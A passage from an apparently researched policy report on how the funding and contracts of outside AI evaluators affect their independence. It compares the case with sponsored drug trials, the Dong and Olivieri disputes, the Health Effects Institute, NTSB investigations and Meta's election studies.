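Accepting free model use complicates METR's policy. An unreleased model has no market price, so free use of one is part of getting access. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, where it would often otherwise have to pay for a model. For this work, $100,000 worth of tokens may help METR almost as much as a cheque for the same amount. Tokens still put less pressure on METR than cash would, because it can't pay salaries with them and no one would lose their job if a company withdrew them.

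Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends paid evaluation by pointing to older industries where evaluators earn a living from their work. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Otherwise, a company could keep the fee unchanged but reward a favorable report with a grant the following year.

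Apollo also excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company being evaluated. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it. Someone who has left a developer with $500,000 in shares they cannot yet sell may lose more from a damaging report than their new employer would earn from the evaluation. A ban on corporate funding would not remove that conflict of interest.

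OpenAI gives the field's need for stable funding as its reason for offering to pay all its outside assessors, whatever they find.

### Does the hope of renewal create pressure?

Suppose a company pays an evaluator £400,000 a year under a contract. The evaluator thinks the company is 90% likely to renew after a mild report and 60% likely to renew after a harsh one. A harsh report would then cost the evaluator £120,000 in expected income. That is 30% of its income if the company is its only client, or 3% if it has ten clients of equal size.

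An evaluator has an incentive to write a mild report if it believes a critical one would make the company less likely to invite it back, even if the company doesn't prefer mild reports. OpenAI and Anthropic have both invited METR back after critical reports, so criticism may hurt an evaluator's chances less than evaluators fear.

An evaluator also has a financial reason to be strict. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments, and an evaluator that helped hide a danger could lose all its clients. This is a serious objection, but a client notices a harsh report at once, while outsiders may never find out that a report was too mild.

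Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Andersen had a strong reputation to protect, but that did not make it strict enough. Enron was an extreme case, but Koivula and Tlaie also point to research finding that financial auditing is systematically biased towards what management wants.

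METR admits that its need for good relationships influenced the Frontier Risk Report, although it took no fee and no company had a veto. This is the best evidence from AI safety for the argument that wanting to be invited back can change a report even without a veto. It is weaker evidence that this pressure changes conclusions, because METR stands by the report's conclusions. It also does not show how much worse the pressure would have been if METR had been paid. Comparing METR's reports with Apollo's would not show this either, because the two organisations test for different things.

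Renewal pressure therefore seems real, but refusing money deals with only part of it. Longer contracts would help paid evaluators. If an evaluator had a three-year contract that the company could not end early without good cause, it would have less reason to worry about renewal each time it wrote a report, at least until the third year.

### A pooled assessment fund

Brundage and colleagues want the field to move away from payment by the companies under audit before it grows much larger. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies instead pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators.

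Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund. That would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on the figures Koivula and Tlaie used in 2025. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and philanthropists could add money. Evaluators would have to move on from any one company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

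Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start the fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The existing fund has money from companies and philanthropists, and the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially ran it.

In the earlier example, the evaluator would no longer lose £120,000 by annoying one company, because the fund would decide who got the next contract. A company could still retaliate by leaving the fund, which would cut the fund's income by 20% if five companies contributed equally. That is much less dangerous to an evaluator than losing its only client, though the fund's managers might start to prefer evaluators who cause less trouble.

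| Decision | Company hires the evaluator | Pooled fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The company | The fund |
| Who decides whether to pay it again? | The company | The fund |
| Who sets the standards for evaluators and methods? | Mostly the company and the evaluator | The fund, with advice from industry and others |
| Who grants access to unreleased models and records? | The company | The company |
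| Who sets the terms for confidentiality and publication? | The company and the evaluator | The same, unless the fund sets common terms |
| Can the company stop paying? | Yes, subject to the contract | Yes, unless a law or contract prevents it |

The fund would separate payment from the choice of evaluator, but the companies would keep the control over access that *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes. A company that disliked the fund's choice could refuse the evaluator access on security grounds or offer a version of the model too limited for the test. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that evaluators need enough access and suggest technical ways to provide it safely, but a secure testing environment only helps if the company agrees to put its model there.

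The fund would not give evaluators the right to publish either. Charnock and colleagues treat full editorial control and freedom from significant commercial ties as separate requirements, and the plan deals mainly with the latter. An evaluator paid by the fund might still have to sign a developer's non-disclosure agreement and submit its report for approval.

The fund could fix much of this by requiring members to accept standard terms. Every company that joined would agree in advance to admit any qualified evaluator the fund chose, redact only specified kinds of information, and give up approval rights. Companies might accept these terms more readily if their rivals had to accept them too. But stricter terms would make a company with something to hide more likely to stay out.

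For that reason, the plan's biggest weakness may be that membership is voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator or influence the outcome. Such a requirement would keep reluctant companies in the fund, and it could also cover access and publication. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from carmakers and the US government, is a precedent for joint funding, but not for access to a company's unreleased product.

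Even without such a law or common terms, a fund could pay for independent tests of models already on sale. These tests would avoid most of the access problem and make a sensible first project. However, they would come too late to affect release decisions and could not examine models that companies use only internally.

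## What does medical research show about sponsors' influence on findings?

Medicine has thousands of sponsored studies, while AI safety has too few sponsored evaluations to compare statistically with unsponsored ones. Drug companies have long paid for trials of their own products, and most trial reports declare who paid, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Researchers can therefore sort trials by funder and count how often the results in each group favour the product.

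### Do company-funded trials favour the company?

The best evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together the papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

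The review reports most of its findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio here is the share of company-funded studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature, so a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | What the ratio could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | 64 in 100 company-funded studies, against 50 in 100 others |
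| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | 67 in 100, against 50 in 100 |
| Agreement between a study's results and its conclusions | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | 75 in 100, against 90 in 100 |

The 50s and the 90 in the last column are invented starting points, because a ratio alone doesn't give the underlying shares. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

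The figure for agreement is the most relevant to control over interpretation because it compares a paper's conclusions with its own results. The two matched less often in company-funded studies. But only six papers measured this, and the confidence interval extends almost to 1, so the true difference could be very small.

The review's evidence is weakest on harms, which makes it harder to apply to AI safety. Only four papers compared how reassuring company-funded trials and other trials were about side effects. The ratio was 1.37, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-funded trials could be much more reassuring than others or considerably less so.

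The reviewers found no difference between company trials and other trials in how researchers assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Company trials were more often good at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. A check of a company's trial against a standard list of errors might well find nothing wrong. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, was concerned that no standard checklist counts company sponsorship as a risk in itself.

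### Why the association does not prove interference

Lundh and colleagues conclude that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. This causal claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because funders were not randomly assigned to trials.

Company-funded trials may succeed more often because companies choose treatments that are more likely to work. A company will seldom pay for a large trial unless earlier results were promising, whereas a public funder may pay for one because doctors can't agree whether a treatment works. This would produce a difference in success rates even if companies had no further contact with the researchers after funding them.

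A company can also choose an easy question, such as whether its drug works better than a weak rival. OpenAI had similar power when it agreed on the seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation.

Unpublished trials could produce the same pattern. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) reports that earlier studies found company trials less likely than others to be published. Suppose companies and public funders each run 100 trials, and 50 in each group favour the product. The public funders publish everything, while the companies publish all 50 favourable trials and only 30 of the unfavourable ones. The published results would then be favourable in 62.5% of company trials and 50% of the others, a ratio of 1.25. That is close to Cochrane's figure, even though nobody changed what any paper said.

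Testing a promising drug or asking an easy question should make both the results and the conclusions more favorable, so these explain less well why the two don't match. A sponsor that edits the text could cause a mismatch, but so could researchers who believe in the drug or hope for another grant.

In animal research too, sponsors' influence on results may differ from their influence on conclusions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* compared animal studies of statins, a common group of heart drugs, and found smaller benefits in the company-sponsored ones. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with company money drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without it. The samples are small, and chance could just about explain the difference in conclusions. One plausible explanation is that a company wants accurate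 animal results before it spends far more on human trials, but would still like the published paper to sound encouraging. An AI developer may have the same mixture of motives when it tests a model before release.

More recent figures are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with company funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successful trials more than failed ones, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

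### What do trial contracts let sponsors do?

Contracts may give sponsors the means to influence papers. Michelle Mello and colleagues asked the administrators who negotiate trial contracts at 122 American medical schools which clauses they would accept, and 107 took part. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005). The administrators disagreed much more about other clauses.

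| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses in the paper | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| The sponsor may draft the paper | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Researchers may not share the data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

So at half of these schools, a sponsor that could not veto a paper could still write its first draft. Sponsors' statistical analyses have also been a source of conflict. In 2000 the company Immune Response brought a $7 million legal action against the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), after researchers refused to let the company insert its own analyses and published negative results for its experimental AIDS vaccine.

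Mello and colleagues warned that companies could take their studies to the more permissive schools, although they found no obvious sign a company could use to identify one. Robert Freedman, a journal editor, worried more about commercial research firms, which generally have no outside board to set policy on contracts. AI developers can likewise choose among evaluators, some of which are commercial firms.

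A survey of administrators can only show what they say they would accept. Other researchers have looked at trial protocols, the detailed plans submitted to an ethics committee before a trial begins. Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006), in *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*, examined Danish protocols after failing to get access to British ones, according to the BMJ. Kasenda and colleagues studied a larger sample from Switzerland, Germany and Canada. The most recent of these studies, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, looked at Danish protocols again.

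| Protocols | Number examined | With limits on publication | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1994–95 | 44 | 40 (91%) | In 22, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the paper |
| Switzerland, Germany and Canada, 2000–03 | 456 that mentioned publication terms | 393 (86%) | The company could reject papers, or at least review them |
| Denmark, 2004 | 44 | 41 (93%) | Similar to 1994–95 |
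| Denmark, 2012–13, fully company-sponsored | 32 | 29 (91%) | Review, delay and sometimes binding comments |

These percentages do not show how often a company could stop publication, because they combine approval rights with review rights. Kasenda and colleagues meant to count the two separately, but the protocols were too ambiguous. Another 191 protocols in their sample mentioned no publication terms. Many of the 393 companies may have had only the right to read a draft and comment, which most universities accept. This could also explain why so many protocols contained limits when most American schools told Mello that they refused vetoes, though the studies also covered different countries.

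Paludan-Müller and colleagues counted each of the sponsor's powers separately. Their full sample had 42 trials, and companies sponsored 10 of them only in part. Sponsors could review papers in 30 of the 42 trials and delay them in 21. Researchers could ignore the sponsor's comments in 14 trials but had to comply with them in 13. In those 13, the sponsor had something close to an approval right, because it could use binding comments to change a conclusion without withholding consent.

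The published papers seldom disclosed these terms. Kasenda and colleagues matched 268 papers to protocols with known publication terms, and 197 of the papers did not mention them. Another 25 implied that the researchers had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those contained a restriction. Companies could also influence the text more directly, since two thirds of all the papers in the study had a company employee among the authors.

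Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the researchers whether companies had used their powers, so the study cannot show how many papers the companies changed or stopped. The best evidence on that question comes from disputes that became public.

### Betty Dong and Boots

Levothyroxine replaces a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid lack. In the 1980s one brand, Synthroid, dominated the American market, helped by its maker's claims that rival versions were not equivalent. In 1987 the maker, Flint Laboratories, asked Betty Dong of UCSF to test those claims. Rennie (1997), in *Thyroid Storm*, writes that both sides expected Synthroid to do best. Drummond Rennie drew on letters and university records, but he was not a neutral observer, because he worked at UCSF and was an editor at JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published Dong's study.

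Dong signed the contract in May 1988. It made her data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The University of California prohibited such clauses and allowed sponsors 30 days to comment, plus 60 more for a patent application, much as the university templates do today. But nobody reviewed the contract centrally, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

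Dong's team gave each patient four versions of the drug in random order, each for at least six weeks, without the main investigators knowing which was which. By the end of 1990 the team had found that all four were equivalent. Dong sent the results to Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, and Boots spent the next four years trying to discredit them.

The *Synthroid Meeting Minutes* (1997) of the FDA, the American drug regulator, record several scientific objections from Boots and its successor, Knoll. The company told the FDA that the researchers had not established that the tablets were chemically equivalent before giving them to patients, and that their measurements varied by 10% to 14%. It said that 17 patients lacked the hormone tests required for entry, and that tablet counts showed patients had not taken the drug as instructed. It also complained that the team had not controlled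 for meals or properly assessed symptoms.

The company also objected that Dong's team had not corrected its analysis for patients' hormone levels before each dose. The team considered this correction inappropriate, partly because it produced negative hormone levels in some cases.

UCSF investigated the study twice and found only minor problems. Rennie thought it was good but not perfect. Average levels of an important hormone were similar across the four versions of the drug, but individual patients' levels differed, which might matter to someone switching brands. Doctors could reasonably have argued about this, but Boots kept them from seeing the study for years.

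JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it on 13 January. University lawyers had reassured her that contracts like hers had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer told her that the university would not defend the researchers if Boots sued. The financial stakes had risen because Boots was looking for a buyer. In March, the chemical company BASF bought it for $1.4 billion and made it part of Knoll.

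Company employees then published the study's data without acknowledging Dong's team. Their article listed 18 "major study limitations", applied the disputed correction, and reached the opposite conclusion. The lead author was an associate editor of the journal that published it.

The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. Knoll had relied on an article suggesting that its drug was superior and had not disclosed Dong's contrary results. Knoll disputed the FDA's finding but agreed that month to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it unchanged in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended.

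Dong's team estimated that patients could save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for a cheaper version, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). If that was right, the delay in publication cost Americans about $2 billion. Knoll apologised for blocking the paper but still disputed its conclusions. Wartofsky, who had represented Knoll at its meeting with the FDA, later criticised the study in a medical journal article, *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations* (1997). By then, other doctors could read Dong's paper and judge Wartofsky's criticisms for themselves.

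Knoll's money also affected people who had signed no contract with the company. JAMA struggled to find expert reviewers without financial ties to Knoll. The company provided more than 60% of the American Thyroid Association's commercial sponsorship, and the association's members narrowly voted against sending a letter asking Knoll to allow publication. Rennie suspected that dependence on Knoll had weakened the association, though he credited it with at least debating the matter.

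The case was extreme, but other researchers had also delayed unwelcome results. Rennie cites a survey of about 2,100 life scientists, 410 of whom had delayed publishing by more than six months. Of those 410, 28% (about 5% of everyone surveyed) did so to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey did not establish whether the scientists or their sponsors had wanted the delay.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

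The second dispute was about warning patients as well as publishing results. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was studying deferiprone, a drug meant to remove excess iron that builds up in people who need regular blood transfusions. The most detailed account is the *Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (2001) from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which campaigns for academic freedom. The report strongly supports Olivieri.

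Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the drug company Apotex in April 1993 for a trial comparing deferiprone with the standard treatment. The contract let Apotex control communication of data for one year after the trial ended. The University of Toronto's policy allowed this at the time. A second contract, from October 1995, covered a long-term study and had no confidentiality clause. Both contracts let Apotex end the trial at any time.

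In early 1996, Olivieri saw signs in the long-term study that the drug was losing its effect, which could let iron build up and damage patients' organs. The hospital's ethics board told her to inform the patients. On 24 May, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told the patients or anyone else. Apotex made these threats even though, according to CAUT, the contract for the long-term study had no confidentiality clause. Olivieri's personal consulting contract with Apotex did contain confidentiality clauses, according to the CMAJ.

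Apotex disputed that the risk existed and called the matter a scientific disagreement. It said it could not allow such information to reach patients. When it applied for licences to sell the drug in 1998, it also alleged that Olivieri had compromised the trial data by breaking the study's rules. Koren had told Apotex that he saw no loss of effect. He later re-analysed the data and published findings that the drug was safe and effective. CAUT found that his papers did not disclose Apotex's funding or mention the risks Olivieri had identified.

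CAUT argued that it made no difference whether Olivieri later proved right. A researcher with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell participants, because otherwise they have not given informed consent to continue. This argument is persuasive, although Apotex had a fair concern that a mistaken warning could put patients off a useful treatment. The company could have asked for the warning to include its view, but it had no good reason to withhold the information altogether.

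In February 1997 Olivieri identified a second possible risk, that the drug was worsening liver scarring. She told patients and regulators despite further legal threats. Meanwhile, the University of Toronto was discussing a multimillion-dollar donation from Apotex for a new research centre. CAUT found that neither the university nor the hospital gave her effective support until early 1999. In January of that year, the hospital removed her as head of its inherited blood disorders programme. An agreement later that month restored her authority and promised her financial support if Apotex sued.

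The hospital commissioned the first official review from Arnold Naimark, whose December 1998 report was less favourable to Olivieri. He faulted her for signing the 1993 contract but criticised the hospital for failing to support her publicly, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Drug Trials Controversy*. He also alleged that she had failed to protect her patients adequately. CAUT concluded that he had relied on incorrect testimony and that she had met her reporting obligations. CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* discusses later decisions by three independent bodies and describes her as exonerated. Regulators in Europe and the United States eventually approved deferiprone for some patients, but that doesn't settle whether Apotex was entitled to withhold the suspected risks from trial participants.

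### Registration, results reporting and editors' rules

Medicine has since adopted several reforms. The first is trial registration, entering a trial's design in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov before the trial begins. By 2005, journals and drug companies had agreed to register all drug trials beyond the earliest phase, PsychiatryOnline reported. Freedman thought this would prevent companies from changing the planned analysis after seeing the data. A company can still change it, but anyone who compares the paper with the register can see the change.

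Registration also tells outsiders that a trial exists. If a register had listed Dong's study, doctors could have seen in 1991 that a comparison of Synthroid with its rivals had finished, and they could have asked where the results were.

A related reform is results reporting, in which researchers post a summary of their results in the database whether or not a journal publishes them. Compliance was poor in a study of leading American academic centres described in Applied Clinical Trials. No centre had published more than 40% of its completed trials within two years, or reported results for more than 41%. These figures are old and cover academic centres rather than companies. Sponsors' vetoes are unlikely to explain all the missing results, since researchers also move on to other work and journals reject papers.

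The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors advises researchers to avoid any agreement that interferes with their access to all the data, or with their freedom to analyse the data and publish when and where they choose. Editors may refuse to consider a paper if the sponsor controlled the right to publish it. The senior author of a collaborative study must certify that they had access to all the data and wrote the paper.

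Contracts did not immediately meet this standard. In a 2002 survey of American medical schools by researchers at Duke University, only 1% of agreements at the typical school gave a multicentre study's authors access to all its data, according to Duke Health. The figure was 50% at institutions that coordinated such trials. Most agreements did give researchers the data from their own site, but a researcher who has data on only 40 of a trial's 1,000 patients cannot check the sponsor's overall conclusion.

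The Danish protocols from 2012 and 2013 suggest that later contracts hadn't changed much either. Companies had some power over publication in 91% of the trials they fully sponsored, the same share as in 1994 and 1995. Both samples are small, and some of these powers are reasonable, but there is no sign that the editors' rules had made them rare.

Transparency has improved more for some documents than for others. Of the 409 highly cited trials with company funding, 359 had a full protocol available and 336 had a statistical analysis plan. Only five made their data openly available, while the rest offered no access or another way to obtain it. Protocols can also be redacted. Journal for Clinical Studies reported that researchers who requested protocols received unredacted copies for 17 of 34 commercial trials, compared with 34 of 36 non-commercial ones. Redactions were most common in the sections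 on outcomes, side effects and the sponsor's access to incoming data, which are the sections an outsider would most need to check for bias.

### What carries over to AI evaluation?

The Dong case should worry AI evaluators who have signed an approval clause and feel safe because the developer has never abused it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had informal understandings with METR that they would check its reports only for sensitive information, and both have let METR publish criticism. Dong's lawyers had similar reason to be confident, because no such contract had ever stopped a publication. The clause became dangerous years later, when the company had a prospective new owner and far more money at stake. An AI developer that is about to sell shares or launch an important product might also reconsider an understanding its former managers reached. If both sides mean what they say, they lose little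 by putting the understanding in the contract.

Olivieri's experience supports a separate exception for urgent warnings. An evaluator may find a serious flaw in a model already in use, and its users may need to know before the evaluator and the developer have agreed on a report. The contract could let the evaluator warn users or a regulator at once, giving only the necessary details. Without this exception, the approval clause in OpenAI's published excerpts would cover such a warning.

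Both researchers also needed someone to defend them. Dong worked for a large university with its own lawyers and a policy in favour of publication, and she still had to withdraw her paper. A small nonprofit evaluator would be in a weaker position against a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A right to publish is more useful if the evaluator has insurance or a funder that has promised to pay for its legal defence.

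The Cochrane ratios, including the 27% higher likelihood of favourable results, do not apply to AI companies' sponsored evaluations. Drug trials in the same field often measure the same outcomes, so researchers can compare them, while AI evaluators often design their own tests. Unreleased models also have no unsponsored comparison group, because developers control access to them.

AI also lacks some of the institutions that exposed the problems in medicine. Ethics committees keep trial protocols, and researchers used these to discover that published papers had left out the sponsors' powers. The FDA could compare Knoll's claims with Dong's manuscript and accuse the company of breaking the law. Journal editors can reject a paper if they dislike the contract behind it, but they have little influence over AI evaluators who publish on their own websites.

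Registration could carry over in part to AI safety research. An evaluator could announce that a study has begun, as Anthropic allowed METR to do for its review of automated research. Fixing the analysis in advance suits a study with a settled question, such as academics' election research with Meta, but it is harder for the many AI evaluators who are looking for behaviour that nobody has predicted. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, could not have planned on their first day to look for falsified transcripts, but they could have registered their original questions and marked what they added later.

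Delaying publication does more damage in AI, because a developer may replace a model within months. A report held back for as long as Dong's would describe a system that hardly anyone still used. But AI companies sometimes need time to fix a security flaw before a report describes it, whereas Dong's measurements of thyroid hormone could not have helped anyone cause harm. Boots could have made its objections to the quality of her study in public after she published.

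## Which arrangements have kept sponsors away from the conclusions?

Medicine's reforms helped outsiders see what sponsors had done, but left many of the sponsors' contractual powers in place. Some other fields have tried to keep sponsors out of the conclusions from the start. Carmakers and the US government jointly fund an institute that studies air pollution. A US government board investigates transport accidents with help from the companies involved. A group of academics studied Facebook and Instagram during an election with their parent company's cooperation. These arrangements can be compared by who pays, who chooses the questions, who holds the data, who writes the conclusions, and what the company may say before release.

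### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a Boston nonprofit that funds and reviews research on air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, set it up with the motor vehicle industry in 1980, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). HEI says the head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives wanted a better way to produce science they could trust.

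The EPA and carmakers typically contribute equally to the Health Effects Institute's core funding, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. The EPA granted it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), by the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, counted 24 manufacturers among the funders. If 24 companies matched the EPA's $5 million in equal shares, each would pay about $208,000 a year, or 2% of the total. A company that stopped paying because it disliked a study would therefore do little damage. The EPA could do much more because it provides about half the money. But if the institute favoured either side to keep its funding, it would risk losing the other's.

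The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors must agree on the members of the Health Effects Institute's board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors for approval. The Research Committee invites proposals, chooses the studies and oversees them. The Review Committee has no part in choosing or overseeing studies, according to MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute*. Once a study is complete, the Review Committee examines the final report and writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes all results, favourable or not, together with the commentary.

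This separation deals with a conflict of interest that would exist even without sponsors. People who chose a study and supervised it for three years would like it to succeed, so they are not the best people to judge it. Suppose a team concludes that a chemical in exhaust fumes is harmless, but followed its subjects for only two years. The team can still publish its own interpretation, and the Review Committee can point out in the same volume that two years is too short to detect most cancers.

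Sponsors have some influence over the questions. The Research Committee draws up a five-year plan with suggestions from sponsors and other interested parties. A carmaker could use this process to argue for research on tyre dust instead of exhaust, but it has no similar role once there are results. HEI Energy's *Sponsors*, which covers a related programme with money from ExxonMobil and others, says the programme selects, oversees and reviews all its research independently of its sponsors. The EPA doesn't review the results either.

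### The air pollution reanalysis

The institute's best-known test came in the 1990s. Harvard researchers had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* reported that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one (95% confidence interval 8% to 47%). A larger study, begun by the American Cancer Society in 1982, also linked fine particles in the air to deaths. It played a central role in setting American limits on these particles, according to DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009).

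Companies that faced the cost of stricter limits wanted to check the data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, so instead of making their records public, it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis of the data.

In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. They then tested whether the results held under different statistical models. In the Harvard data, the audit found some missing follow-up, which added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (a person-year is one person followed for one year), a small correction for so large a study. The team reproduced almost all the original numbers, including the 26%.

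The team also broadly confirmed the Cancer Society results, but found that sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, was associated with deaths and that allowing for it weakened the link with particles. The association with particles was stronger among people with less education. The institute published the reanalysis in July 2000 with a commentary by its Review Committee. In 2009 it published an extended analysis of the Cancer Society study, which found that the effect on deaths from heart disease might be much larger than scientists had thought.

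So an institute that got about half its core money from vehicle makers confirmed findings that supported stricter pollution rules. This is good evidence that the sponsors did not control its conclusions. It is weaker evidence that they did not influence its choice of topics, because the political argument over the two studies had made this topic almost impossible to avoid.

### How the NTSB uses companies' expertise

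The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US government agency, funded by Congress, that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents on roads, railways, water and pipelines. It can't employ a specialist in every engine and control system, so it brings in companies that can supply the specialists it needs, and these companies become "parties" to the investigation.

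By law, the Federal Aviation Administration is a party to every aviation investigation. The NTSB chooses the other parties, and a company can't appeal if the board leaves it out. Companies may send only people with relevant technical knowledge. *Parties to the Investigation* adds that they can't send anyone who works on legal claims.

In NTSB investigations, parties take part directly only while investigators are establishing the facts. NTSB (2024) states in its guidance that it alone analyses the facts, determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations. Its staff draft the report, and its five board members vote on the probable cause and any changes to the draft. A company may submit proposed findings and analysis, but the board can reject them.

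If an engine breaks apart in flight, for example, the manufacturer's engineer can help examine the broken part and record that a crack started at a bolt hole. The NTSB decides whether the cause was bad design, poor maintenance or a missed inspection. The manufacturer can argue in writing that the airline missed an inspection, and the airline can argue that no inspection would have found the crack. Because the parties often have opposing interests, each has a reason to check the facts the other supplies.

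The rules also restrict what companies may say and withhold. Parties generally can't release information from an investigation before the NTSB does. An airline association once asked the NTSB to consider exceptions, and there is a reasonable case for some, since an airline that learns of a dangerous fault may need to check the rest of its fleet at once. A company can mark privileged material when it submits an internal review, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Parties to the investigation*, the NTSB decides whether the investigation requires making it public. OpenAI, by contrast, made that decision itself in the Hugging Face investigation.

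The NTSB has enforced the restrictions against large companies. In April 2018 it removed Tesla as a party to an investigation of a fatal crash after the company publicly discussed the possible causes. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to information from an investigation of a panel blowout on an airliner because Boeing had given reporters nonpublic details. Both investigations continued, since the NTSB can legally compel companies to produce evidence.

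### Criticism of the party system

The most serious criticism is that companies facing expensive lawsuits help establish the facts on which those lawsuits may depend. The NTSB does not decide who is liable, and the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". But if the board finds that a design flaw caused a crash, lawyers for the victims' families will have a much better idea of where to look.

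The RAND Corporation, which the NTSB had asked to review its work, raised this conflict of interest around the end of the 1990s and recommended that the board rely more on outside experts with no stake in the result. Lawyers for families have also complained that the companies' role lets them see the evidence early, while families have no such role.

The ban on companies joining the analysis doesn't fully answer this criticism. A manufacturer may employ the only people who know that a component failed in a test ten years earlier. If none of them mentions the test, investigators with the power to compel evidence may not know to ask for it, and the board will write its own conclusion from incomplete facts.

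RAND's recommendation is probably better than excluding companies altogether. Without the manufacturer's engineers, investigators would take longer and make more mistakes, and an outside expert who knows similar engines could tell when the engineers' answers were incomplete. Such experts are harder for AI evaluators to find, because few people outside a developer have worked on systems like its newest models.

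### The Facebook and Instagram studies

In August 2020, Facebook (now Meta) announced a partnership with academics to study how its platforms affected political attitudes during that year's US election. Professors Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose 15 other researchers. Facebook (2020) set out the terms publicly and pointed readers to the contract.

Meta paid for the research but did not pay the outside researchers. The two teams had to record their hypotheses and methods in advance and release these plans when the papers came out. Meta could review papers before publication and remove confidential or personal information, but it could not reject them. In the terms of AI evaluation contracts, it had a review right and a limited redaction right, but no approval right.

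An advance plan makes it harder to choose which results to report after seeing them. If a team measures 20 outcomes and none has changed, about one should still look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. A team that wanted to embarrass Meta could report only that one, and a team that wanted to please Meta could leave out an outcome that really had changed. If the team had listed all 20 outcomes in advance, the omissions would be noticeable.

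In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmically ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In another, they removed reshared posts. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), from Tucker's research centre, CSMaP, reported that the algorithms strongly affected what people saw, but that changing them for a few months did not sway political attitudes.

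Facebook had hoped for the project's first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, but the first four of 16 or 17 planned papers appeared in July 2023. The delay was partly due to the project's size, which involved hundreds of thousands of users. Meta was already preparing for the next election by then, and the project's observer thought the results were unlikely to lead to major changes before it.

### Wagner's verdict

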